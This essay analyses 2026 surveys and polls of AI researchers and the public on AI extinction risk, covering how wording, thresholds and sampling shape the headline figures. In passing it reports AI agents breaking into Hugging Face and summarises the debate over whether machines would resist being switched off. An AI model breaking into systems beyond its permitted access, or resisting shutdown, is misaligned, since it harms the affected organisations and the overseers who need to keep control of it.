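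The 2023 edition had the same problem. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 all said that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5 percent figure a mean, but the mean was three times as high.

In the autumn of 2026 there were also several different 10 percents in the news:

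| Source of the figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, median answer in December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, "more than 10 percent" | The death of all humans | The next decade |
| More than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses | The next five years, without more safeguards |

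The third comes from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, which also discusses extinction. Under that definition, a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would count as a catastrophe. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes Hubinger's personal estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", so a reader who had also heard about the AI Impacts survey could easily think the two confirmed each other.

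### Objections to the questions

In 2023, AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take a survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines better than humans at every task. Almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and he would rather see money spent on assessing each risk in detail.

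Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Critics had also pointed out that AI Impacts receives money from funders associated with effective altruism. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against fearing extinction from AI.

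Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to some of the questions but not to the general one about extinction, because respondents who think such machines will never exist can answer zero. His complaint that respondents did not have to justify their numbers is stronger, and the effects of wording support it. In the December 2024 edition, the median respondent expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about the automation of every occupation, the median was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast. In the 2023 edition the gap was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

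AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, concedes that answers are sensitive to framing and explains why the survey includes several wordings of the same question. This is good practice because it lets researchers measure the effect of framing, which would also be present in a survey with only one wording.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey. He objected that its questions mention extinction without saying how it would happen. He also said that such vague notions draw attention from more urgent problems, as an editorial in *Nature* had argued in 2023.

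### Who answers

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to an AI Impacts survey because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys overrepresent junior people and those keen to be heard. She also noted that AI Impacts hadn't recruited from the leading AI ethics conferences. A reader commenting on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suggested that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey.

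If researchers who see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, the 51 percent in the latest results would correspond to about 34 percent of the people invited. If they were half as likely to respond, the true share would be about 68 percent. Nobody knows the direction of the bias. AI Impacts has compared respondents with people who didn't reply, but only on what it knows about both groups, which doesn't include their opinions about extinction. The UCL survey had an even lower response rate, so its 3 percent figure has the same weakness.

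Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to an event at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer to a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' general question was 50.5 percent. In autumn 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

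Trends in researchers' views are also hard to measure because surveys differ in who answers them. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33 percent of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56 percent of experts in a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center. Researchers may have become less optimistic between the two surveys, or the surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

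### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk from AI. The survey collected answers from 111 people who work or study in AI, about 10 percent of the 1,090 who received it. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from 42 earlier interviews in which AI researchers had responded to the standard arguments for existential risk. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

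| Statement | All: agree | Safety researchers: average | Academics: average | Industry: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
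| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted more caution.

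In the first row, 77 percent of respondents (78 percent in Field's summary) agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The high agreement in the first row is therefore weaker support for those who give the warnings than it seems. As with joint statements, mild wording attracts agreement from people who disagree about nearly everything else.

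Academics agreed with safety researchers much more on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge than on whether people can always turn an AI off. The usual short version of the warning focuses on why a machine would resist being turned off, but these answers suggest that many researchers still need an explanation of why it would succeed.

The comparison is weak because it includes so few safety researchers, probably only seven. They made up 9.3 percent of the sample, and every average reported for them is a whole number of sevenths. Most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which Field also belonged to.

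### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field also measured how well respondents knew certain terms. According to the summary, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals favour the same intermediate steps. The paper's table contradicts this. In the table, 63 percent had never heard of the idea or had only heard of it, so the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it. Either way, most of these experts weren't familiar with the term for a central part of the argument. A third knew little or nothing about the alignment problem itself.

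The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that communicators should start by explaining the basic concepts. That would help if people are unconcerned because nobody has explained the argument to them. But people's level of concern may instead affect how much they learn. Someone who finds the subject far-fetched won't read papers about it, while someone frightened by it may read dozens and then take a job in the field. A survey taken at one time would find the same correlation in both cases.

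An engineer may also understand the argument for instrumental convergence without knowing the term, for example by recognizing that a machine can't finish its task once somebody has switched it off. The term comes from writers who worry about AI, so whether someone knows it depends partly on which writers they read.

Field found a smaller gap in the opposite direction, with the most concerned respondents knowing slightly less about some standard machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could argue from this that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works, and that argument would be no stronger or weaker than the one about instrumental convergence.

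Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts, including Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* and a *Wired* article that didn't mention AGI or extinction, and measured agreement before and after reading. This is the right design because random assignment can separate cause from effect, but with 111 respondents, only about 28 read each text, too few to detect anything but a large effect. A larger version could test whether an explanation changes experts' minds.

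In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about the risk and found, as Field reports, that they preferred technical material written by and for machine-learning researchers to philosophical essays. Stories about kings, genies and paperclips may therefore be a poor way to introduce the risk to the people who build AI systems.

### The sceptics' reasons

The most prominent sceptic is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his p(doom) as below 0.01 percent, compared with 20 percent for Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton. All three know roughly the same facts about how neural networks work, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain the difference.

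LeCun has argued for years that the urge to dominate comes from evolution in social animals, and that an intelligent machine would lack it unless somebody built it in. Russell replies that a machine could have a reason to resist being switched off without any such urge, since a robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way. LeCun has answered that engineers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. Both then accept that a machine could have a reason to resist, but they disagree about whether engineers will find safeguards that work before they need them. LeCun expects engineers to learn from early mistakes with weaker machines.

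LeCun told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get most of their information through AI. Both this danger and loss of control over AI could be real, but the remedies conflict. LeCun favours releasing models openly so that no company controls them, while someone who fears loss of control will point out that nobody can recall a model once it has been copied thousands of times.

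Many less famous researchers doubt that present methods will lead to anything so powerful. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This view concerns when and how such a machine will arrive, so someone can hold it and still accept the whole argument about misalignment. The usual reply is that a breakthrough could come at any time. Expectations can also change quickly. The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected machines that outdo people at every task by 2061, but in the December 2024 edition the median was 2042.

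Van Erven's complaint that nobody specifies a mechanism is difficult to satisfy. When an author supplies one, as Yudkowsky and Soares did with their fictional AI called Sable, critics can attack its weakest step. The best response may be to describe several possible routes to disaster and make clear that none of them is a prediction.

Some researchers worry most about how people understand and talk about AI. In the UCL survey, 5.4 percent named poor public understanding as their greatest worry and 5.1 percent named hype. Fewer named existential risk than either of these. One respondent complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Another said they worried about nothing because "it's just a software".

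### A poll after the wave

All of these surveys were done before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before the warnings that September. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly two thirds found it plausible that AI could become a major threat to humanity within five years, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. For the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 percent chose malicious use and 28.2 percent chose effects such as economic upheaval and the concentration of power. Fewer chose misalignment than either of these.

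The poll is weak evidence. Alliancy doesn't say how Cybernews found the 103 researchers, and even with a random sample of that size, a result of 50 percent could be off by about 10 points in either direction. The researchers also answered within a month of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, while it was getting heavy news coverage.

Alliancy's headline says that researchers fear the uses of AI most. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) appears to cover the same poll and leads with the finding that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Alliancy reports that nearly 40 percent wanted to slow it down and 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt.

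In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, only 34 percent had preferred a slower pace. The events of 2026 may have changed researchers' minds, but the difference could also arise because the two surveys used different questions and reached different people. AI Impacts could find out by repeating its question word for word with a new sample from the same conferences.

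## What opinion polls show about the public

In September 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI might end humanity was 17, 37, 63 or 73 percent, depending on the poll and on who added up the answers. Most of that spread comes from differences in the questions and in how the answers were combined, as it did in the surveys of AI researchers. Polls of the public have one advantage over those surveys, which is that pollsters select or weight their samples to resemble the adult population, so the results depend less on who chooses to answer an unsolicited email.

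### Five polls in four weeks

The polls followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Politico commissioned a poll from Public First, a London research firm, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the American results by party. Reuters conducted its poll with the polling company Ipsos, and The Straits Times ran the Reuters story as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports results from the Associated Press's polling centre with the research organisation NORC. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) present their own surveys. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the size of Quinnipiac's sample.

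| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults online | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | September | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Most wanted to slow it, not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults online | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
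| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | Published in early October | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Only the Politico and Quinnipiac questions in the table are about human survival. The other three are about the speed of AI progress, which people may want to slow because they fear for their jobs or dislike a nearby data centre. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers.

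The answers a poll offers also affect how radical the public looks. Politico asked respondents whether AI was already good enough and development should pause, or whether development should continue for the sake of the benefits. 48 percent wanted a pause and 31 percent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. Many of Politico's 48 percent would probably have chosen to slow down if offered that option.

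### Where to draw the line

Politico's question about the destruction of humanity had a scale of answers, three of which are in the table. Another 15 percent of Americans chose "very small risk" and 7 percent saw no threat, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. The remaining 15 percent or so presumably didn't know.

Politico added up the top three answers and reported that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", which Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes. But people who see a very small risk also think that AI could destroy humanity, so the statement is literally true of 78 percent of Americans. The figure would fall to 37 percent without the "moderate" answers, which could be left out because one person may mean a 5 percent risk by that word and another 40 percent.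 Counting only those who think the outcome almost certain would give 17 percent.

| Answers counted | All | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Also significant risk | 37% | 34% | 43% |
| Also moderate risk | 63% | 61% | 72% |

The gap between Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters depends on the same decision. It is zero in the first row and 11 points in the last, so a journalist could truthfully report that the parties agree or that they disagree, and Blaze Media reported that they agree.

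News reports changed the results further. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a report from the Turkish agency Anadolu, says beneath its headline that about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk". Only 26 percent chose "moderate", and most of the 63 percent chose a higher level of risk. The Common Dreams headline says 63 percent of Americans fear the end of humanity, but respondents rated the size of the risk, and someone can consider a risk moderate without fearing it.

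### "Concerned", "likely" and "could potentially"

Quinnipiac's 73 percent is the highest of the four figures, and its question was the easiest to say yes to. Quinnipiac asked about concern, which depends on both how likely something is and how bad it would be. The words "could potentially" made it even easier to agree. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could truthfully answer "somewhat concerned."

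Questions about likelihood produce lower figures. In a Yahoo/YouGov survey of October 2025, reported by Android Central, 53 percent of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity. About eight months later, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The fear probably didn't halve in those months, since other polls showed Americans growing warier of AI. Some respondents may have taken "destroy humanity" to include the ruin of their way of life as well as extinction, and registered voters differ from adults in general. Because the two wordings weren't randomly assigned, the polls can't show how much each difference contributed.

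Naming AI in a poll question probably affects the answers too. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, and 41 percent were concerned. Because AI is a technology, at least as many people should worry about this as about AI ending the human race. Yet on a separate YouGov question about AI, concern was slightly higher even among conservatives, the less worried side, at 44 percent. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had been similarly inconsistent when asked about a specific cause of disaster.

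An older survey gives reason for some caution about all such answers. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. Seventy percent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to cause it, 62 percent said the same of an act of God, 44 percent of AI and 25 percent of an alien invasion. If a quarter of adults will say this about aliens, some of those who tell a pollster that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are probably expressing a mood rather than making a forecast.

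### People with AI, or AI by itself

People who fear that AI will end humanity may be thinking of terrorists using it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 12 percent gave no opinion.

The 73 percent in Quinnipiac's headline is therefore not the share of people who fear misalignment. At least 40 percent of the public were concerned about human survival but didn't choose AI agents as their greater worry. The 33 percent who did choose agents isn't an accurate measure of fear of misalignment either. It leaves out people who worry about both dangers but slightly more about misuse, and it may also include people who were thinking of an agent following a criminal's instructions.

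A third of the public is still a large share for a danger that had hardly come up in politics before that summer. By late September, anyone who had followed the news about the break-in at Hugging Face could picture an autonomous agent doing damage. Quinnipiac hasn't reported asking the same question earlier, so it is unclear whether the share was much lower in the spring.

When pollsters ask about AI in everyday life, people express other worries. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes an April Fox News poll in which 63 percent of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13 percent thought it helps. For American jobs, the figures were 56 and 21 percent. In YouGov's March survey about technology, more than 80 percent were concerned about misinformation, twice as many as were concerned about the end of the human race.

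One person can also hold more than one of these fears. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, said that people relate to it, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A poll could count him under jobs or under loss of control, depending on its question.

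### Believing the warnings and trusting the people who give them

Politico also asked whether AI leaders believe their own warnings. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that about half of Americans thought they do, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products seem more powerful or important. The Turkish newspaper is careless elsewhere, since it says a third of Americans chose "moderate" where other accounts say 26 percent. But the French results look similar. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that 49.2 percent thought the warnings were sincere and 25.4 percent thought they were marketing, a view that was more common among people aged 25 to 34, at 34.2 percent.

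The two reports disagree about whose sincerity was in question. Cumhuriyet refers to company executives, while Clubic refers to employees of AI laboratories. The difference matters because employees and chief executives differ in what they stand to gain.

People can believe that the leaders of AI companies are sincere without trusting them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in these leaders. If the Politico and Quinnipiac samples are comparable, about a quarter of Americans must think that the leaders mean what they say and also distrust them. A leader who keeps building a product that he says might kill everyone gives people who believe him a good reason to distrust him.

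This suggests the marketing objection has persuaded only a minority, even after a week in which the president's circle promoted it. It also means companies can't count on people who believe in the danger to support letting them handle it themselves. In the same survey, 86 percent wanted to make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

### Did the September warnings change minds?

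Comparing results from different pollsters can be misleading. In May 2026, an Economist poll by YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, published after a month of warnings, the figure was 64 percent. The lower figure doesn't show that Coxon and Amodei had calmed the public. The two pollsters recruit people differently and may word the question differently, which can easily produce a 7-point gap.

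Polls can show a change in opinion only when the same pollster repeats the same question over time. Several organisations do this. The Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports its results from June. Gallup and Bentley University ask about the harm and good AI does (Gallup, 2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* includes results going back to 2023.

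| Repeated question | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | About the same (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026, before September) |
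| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

The Reuters/Ipsos series has the best timing, because its August poll came after OpenAI had admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face but before Coxon resigned. The figure rose 3 points from August to September, but with about 1,277 respondents each month, chance alone can produce a difference of nearly 4. The September figure was still the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. Although 69 percent of respondents had followed the news about calls for a slowdown, the warning seems to have moved this measure very little, if at all.

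Answers to Quinnipiac's question changed even less over a longer period. But both questions are about AI's effects on society or people's daily lives, which neither Coxon nor Evan Hubinger had discussed. Someone might read their posts and become much more afraid of superintelligence while still finding chatbots useful. YouGov's question about the end of humanity would best measure the effect of their warnings, but its latest result can be compared only with one from three years earlier, when ChatGPT was a few months old. One month of warnings could therefore explain at most part of the change.

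The longer-running polls show that Americans had become warier of AI before the September warnings. In Pew's polls, the share who were wary had already reached 52 percent by 2023. In Gallup's, opinions of AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, most of all among young adults. The gap between Gallup's 39 percent and Quinnipiac's 53 percent overstates the difference in opinion, because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and many do.

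Two surveys from earlier in 2026 could serve as a baseline if they are repeated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans some of its questions in February and March and again in June and July. Around 1 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens to choose the words that described their feelings about advances in AI. Of these, 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical".

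### A party gap opens on the left

In the YouGov series, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023, and conservatives are still about as worried as they were then. The 17-point gap comes entirely from liberals becoming more worried. This doesn't fit the idea that Trump had persuaded Republicans to worry less by the time of the survey.

Other polls from the autumn point in the same direction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans, in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's May poll, the two parties were only 9 points apart on the speed of AI development.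 Republicans may have moved towards the president's position over the summer, but this again compares results from two different pollsters.

Democrats and Republicans remain close on AI by American standards. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether Trump or Harris would do better on several issues. The parties were 65 points apart on regulating AI, the smallest gap on any issue, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. The question measures loyalty to a candidate more than opinion about AI, so even an issue on which the parties agreed completely might show a large gap.

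### Outside the United States

Politico's survey also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with 12,407 respondents in all. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55 and 65 percent in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and on average 12 percent thought it almost certain.

The comparison between France and the United States also depends on the threshold chosen. Nearly the same share of people saw at least a moderate risk, 62.3 percent in France and 63 percent in the United States. But 17 percent of Americans thought destruction almost certain, compared with 12.2 percent of the French, so Americans were about 40 percent more likely to hold that view.

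Support for a pause ranged from 45.1 percent in Germany to 50.8 percent in Britain. Digi24's Romanian article *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* opens by saying that a majority of adults wanted a pause, and only later says that about half did. The Russian site 72news.ru made a worse mistake, presenting the same figures as the shares of people who see the risk.

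It is unclear whether the warnings "spread" abroad, as Digi24 also puts it, because many Britons were already worried. In December 2025, before Coxon's warnings, YouGov found that 75 percent of 1,287 British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Quinnipiac found almost the same share in the United States nine months later with a similar question. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings, reports rising worry in Britain, but Britons had been losing enthusiasm for AI for some time. In a 32-country survey, Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that 62 percent of Britons felt nervous about products that use AI, compared with an average of 50 percent, and that the share who felt excited had dropped by 8 points in a year. Ipsos counts Britain, the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and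 New Zealand as the more anxious group. Its question concerns products and services, so the results are limited evidence of attitudes to superintelligence.

Politico also asked respondents whether they would accept their country falling behind in AI if it meant a safer and more responsible approach. About 53 percent in Britain and Canada said they would. The French were split, with 42.6 percent willing and 40.2 percent unwilling. Half of French men were unwilling, compared with 31 percent of French women. So a pause is less popular when people are asked to consider its drawbacks as well as the risks it would reduce.

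### Worried, but about other things more

Jain's poll is the clearest evidence of how high a priority AI is for voters, because it asked the same people about both extinction and their priorities. Although 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

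Voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as an important issue. Of every 100 voters, 27 thought extinction likely, and 25 of those did not name AI. That leaves 2 who did, or about 7 percent of the 27. Of the other 73 voters, 4 named AI, or about 5 percent. The figures are rounded, so the small difference could disappear, but it can't be large.

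Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which claims more than the poll shows, because a voter who ranked AI third would count as not caring. The poll ran from 29 May to 3 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the September warnings.

Other countries show the same pattern. When Britain's Office for National Statistics (2026) asked adults in June about important issues facing the country, 88 percent chose the cost of living, 78 percent the health service and 70 percent the economy. When asked about AI itself, they mostly mentioned the difficulty of identifying fake news and the use of personal data without consent. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that works on public awareness of AI risk, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland for a June 2025 report. Respondents ranked AI low among their worries but tended to expect it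 to make many of the others worse. Voters may therefore think of AI when a politician talks about wages or fake news, even if they rank AI itself near the bottom.

Few people have protested over the risk of extinction from AI. In June 2025 a protest by the campaign group PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office drew about 60 people. On 21 September 2026 its activists repeated the warnings from Anthropic in front of the European Parliament in Brussels. Turnout depends on organisation as well as feeling, and a young campaign group can't bring in busloads of supporters as unions and churches can. Still, taken at face value, the 17 percent in Politico's poll would mean that some 45 million American adults believe that they or their descendants will almost certainly be wiped out, and one would expect larger protests if so many people believed this.

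### What an election can show

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are a poor test of how much voters care about superintelligence, because voters could use their ballots to act on a fear of it only if the candidates offered different answers. In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, though 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Respondents to the Fox News poll in April were split almost evenly, with 51 percent preferring the Democrats on AI and 46 percent the Republicans. Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon on the right were both calling for the government to act, so a voter who agreed with them would not have learned from them which party to choose.

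AI came up in major races mostly through data centres. An earlier AP poll, described by Common Dreams, found that about 60 percent of voters supported limits on new ones, whatever their party. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are separate forms of hostility to the same thing. If so, the defeat of a candidate who had welcomed a data centre would show what residents thought of its noise and electricity bills. A race between two candidates who agreed about data centres but disagreed about banning superintelligence would be much better evidence of fear of extinction, as would an exit poll that let voters name their most important issue without a list.

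### Shallow fear or slow politics

One explanation for the gap between concern and salience is that the stated fear is shallow. Saying "moderate risk" in an online survey takes a second and commits the respondent to nothing. A quarter of Americans say that aliens are a likely cause of extinction, and those who expect extinction from AI have nearly the same priorities as other voters. People are also using AI more. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who had never used an AI tool had fallen from 33 to 27 percent in a year, while the share who used one to analyse data had risen from 17 to 27 percent.

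Using chatbots is weak evidence that someone isn't worried about superintelligence, because refusing to use them would do nothing to prevent it. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Unfamiliarity with the technology therefore doesn't fully explain the concern. People can also worry about a risk without naming it as a top political issue. Most Americans in the same survey thought nuclear weapons could plausibly wipe out humanity, but people rarely name nuclear war as one of their main political concerns. They tend to name problems that affect them now and that they expect a government to do something about.

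The rival explanation is that the concern is real but politics hasn't yet provided a way to act on it. By June 2026, according to CBS News, two-thirds of Americans thought that government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. In September the president rejected new guardrails, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, says that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do" and that either party could benefit from convincing people it has the right approach. If this explanation is right, AI has low salience only because nobody has mobilized the public's concern yet.

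That explanation fits the general wish for caution well. Majorities want slower development or independent standards in nearly every poll, whatever the wording, and in the Reuters/Ipsos survey 73 percent said safe development was more important than staying ahead of other countries. These preferences have lasted through a year in which the federal government mostly did the opposite. They are also conditional, since almost half of Trump voters told Public First that the United States must not fall behind even if that meant taking risks.

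Lack of faith in politicians can't be the whole reason why people who expect extinction don't name AI as a top issue, because people who doubt that the government will fix the cost of living still name the cost of living. The June evidence suggests that most of the expectation of extinction was shallow, meaning that it was connected to very little else people thought or wanted. Asking voters the same two questions again would show whether the warnings had deepened it. If the share who rank AI among their top issues had risen from 6 percent, and had risen most among the 27 percent who expect extinction, the people who gave the warnings could claim an effect that the headline figures don't measure.

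## Experiments on wording, tone and theme

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of one message on people's views, which polls taken in September 2026 can't do because the whole country was hearing the same news. Researchers have run a few such experiments on warnings about AI, along with some less rigorous tests. Most of the studies are small, several come from people who want the public to take the danger more seriously, and the one that best tests tone is a student's dissertation.

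### Human-like words and individual victims

Critics of words such as "wants" and "thinks" assume that these words change how readers see AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Americans recruited online. They took published explainers about language models and recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or purchases, and prepared two versions of each. One version states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other states that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages, and also took a comprehension test.

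The choice of words made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors. A factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means the answers would be ten times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. With both technologies combined (718 readers), the results favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures and were inconclusive on the other. One of the twelve was a set of questions about people losing control of AI, although its result was inconclusive for the language-model texts alone.

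The study by Hou and colleagues doesn't settle the argument over the word "wants", because they deliberately chose neutral explainers, whereas in a sentence like "the system wants to stay on" the verb is part of the warning. They also point out that small effects could build up over years of reading about machines that think.

Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Hou and colleagues included it to check that a single sitting could change people's answers. They chose frightening texts because a 2025 survey experiment by Palm and co-authors in *Science Communication* had suggested that stressing risk can shape how people see AI. After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence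 in safety testing (with a factor of about 37). These factors measure the strength of the evidence that answers changed, not the size of the change. The result on loss of control, the topic closest to alignment, was inconclusive.

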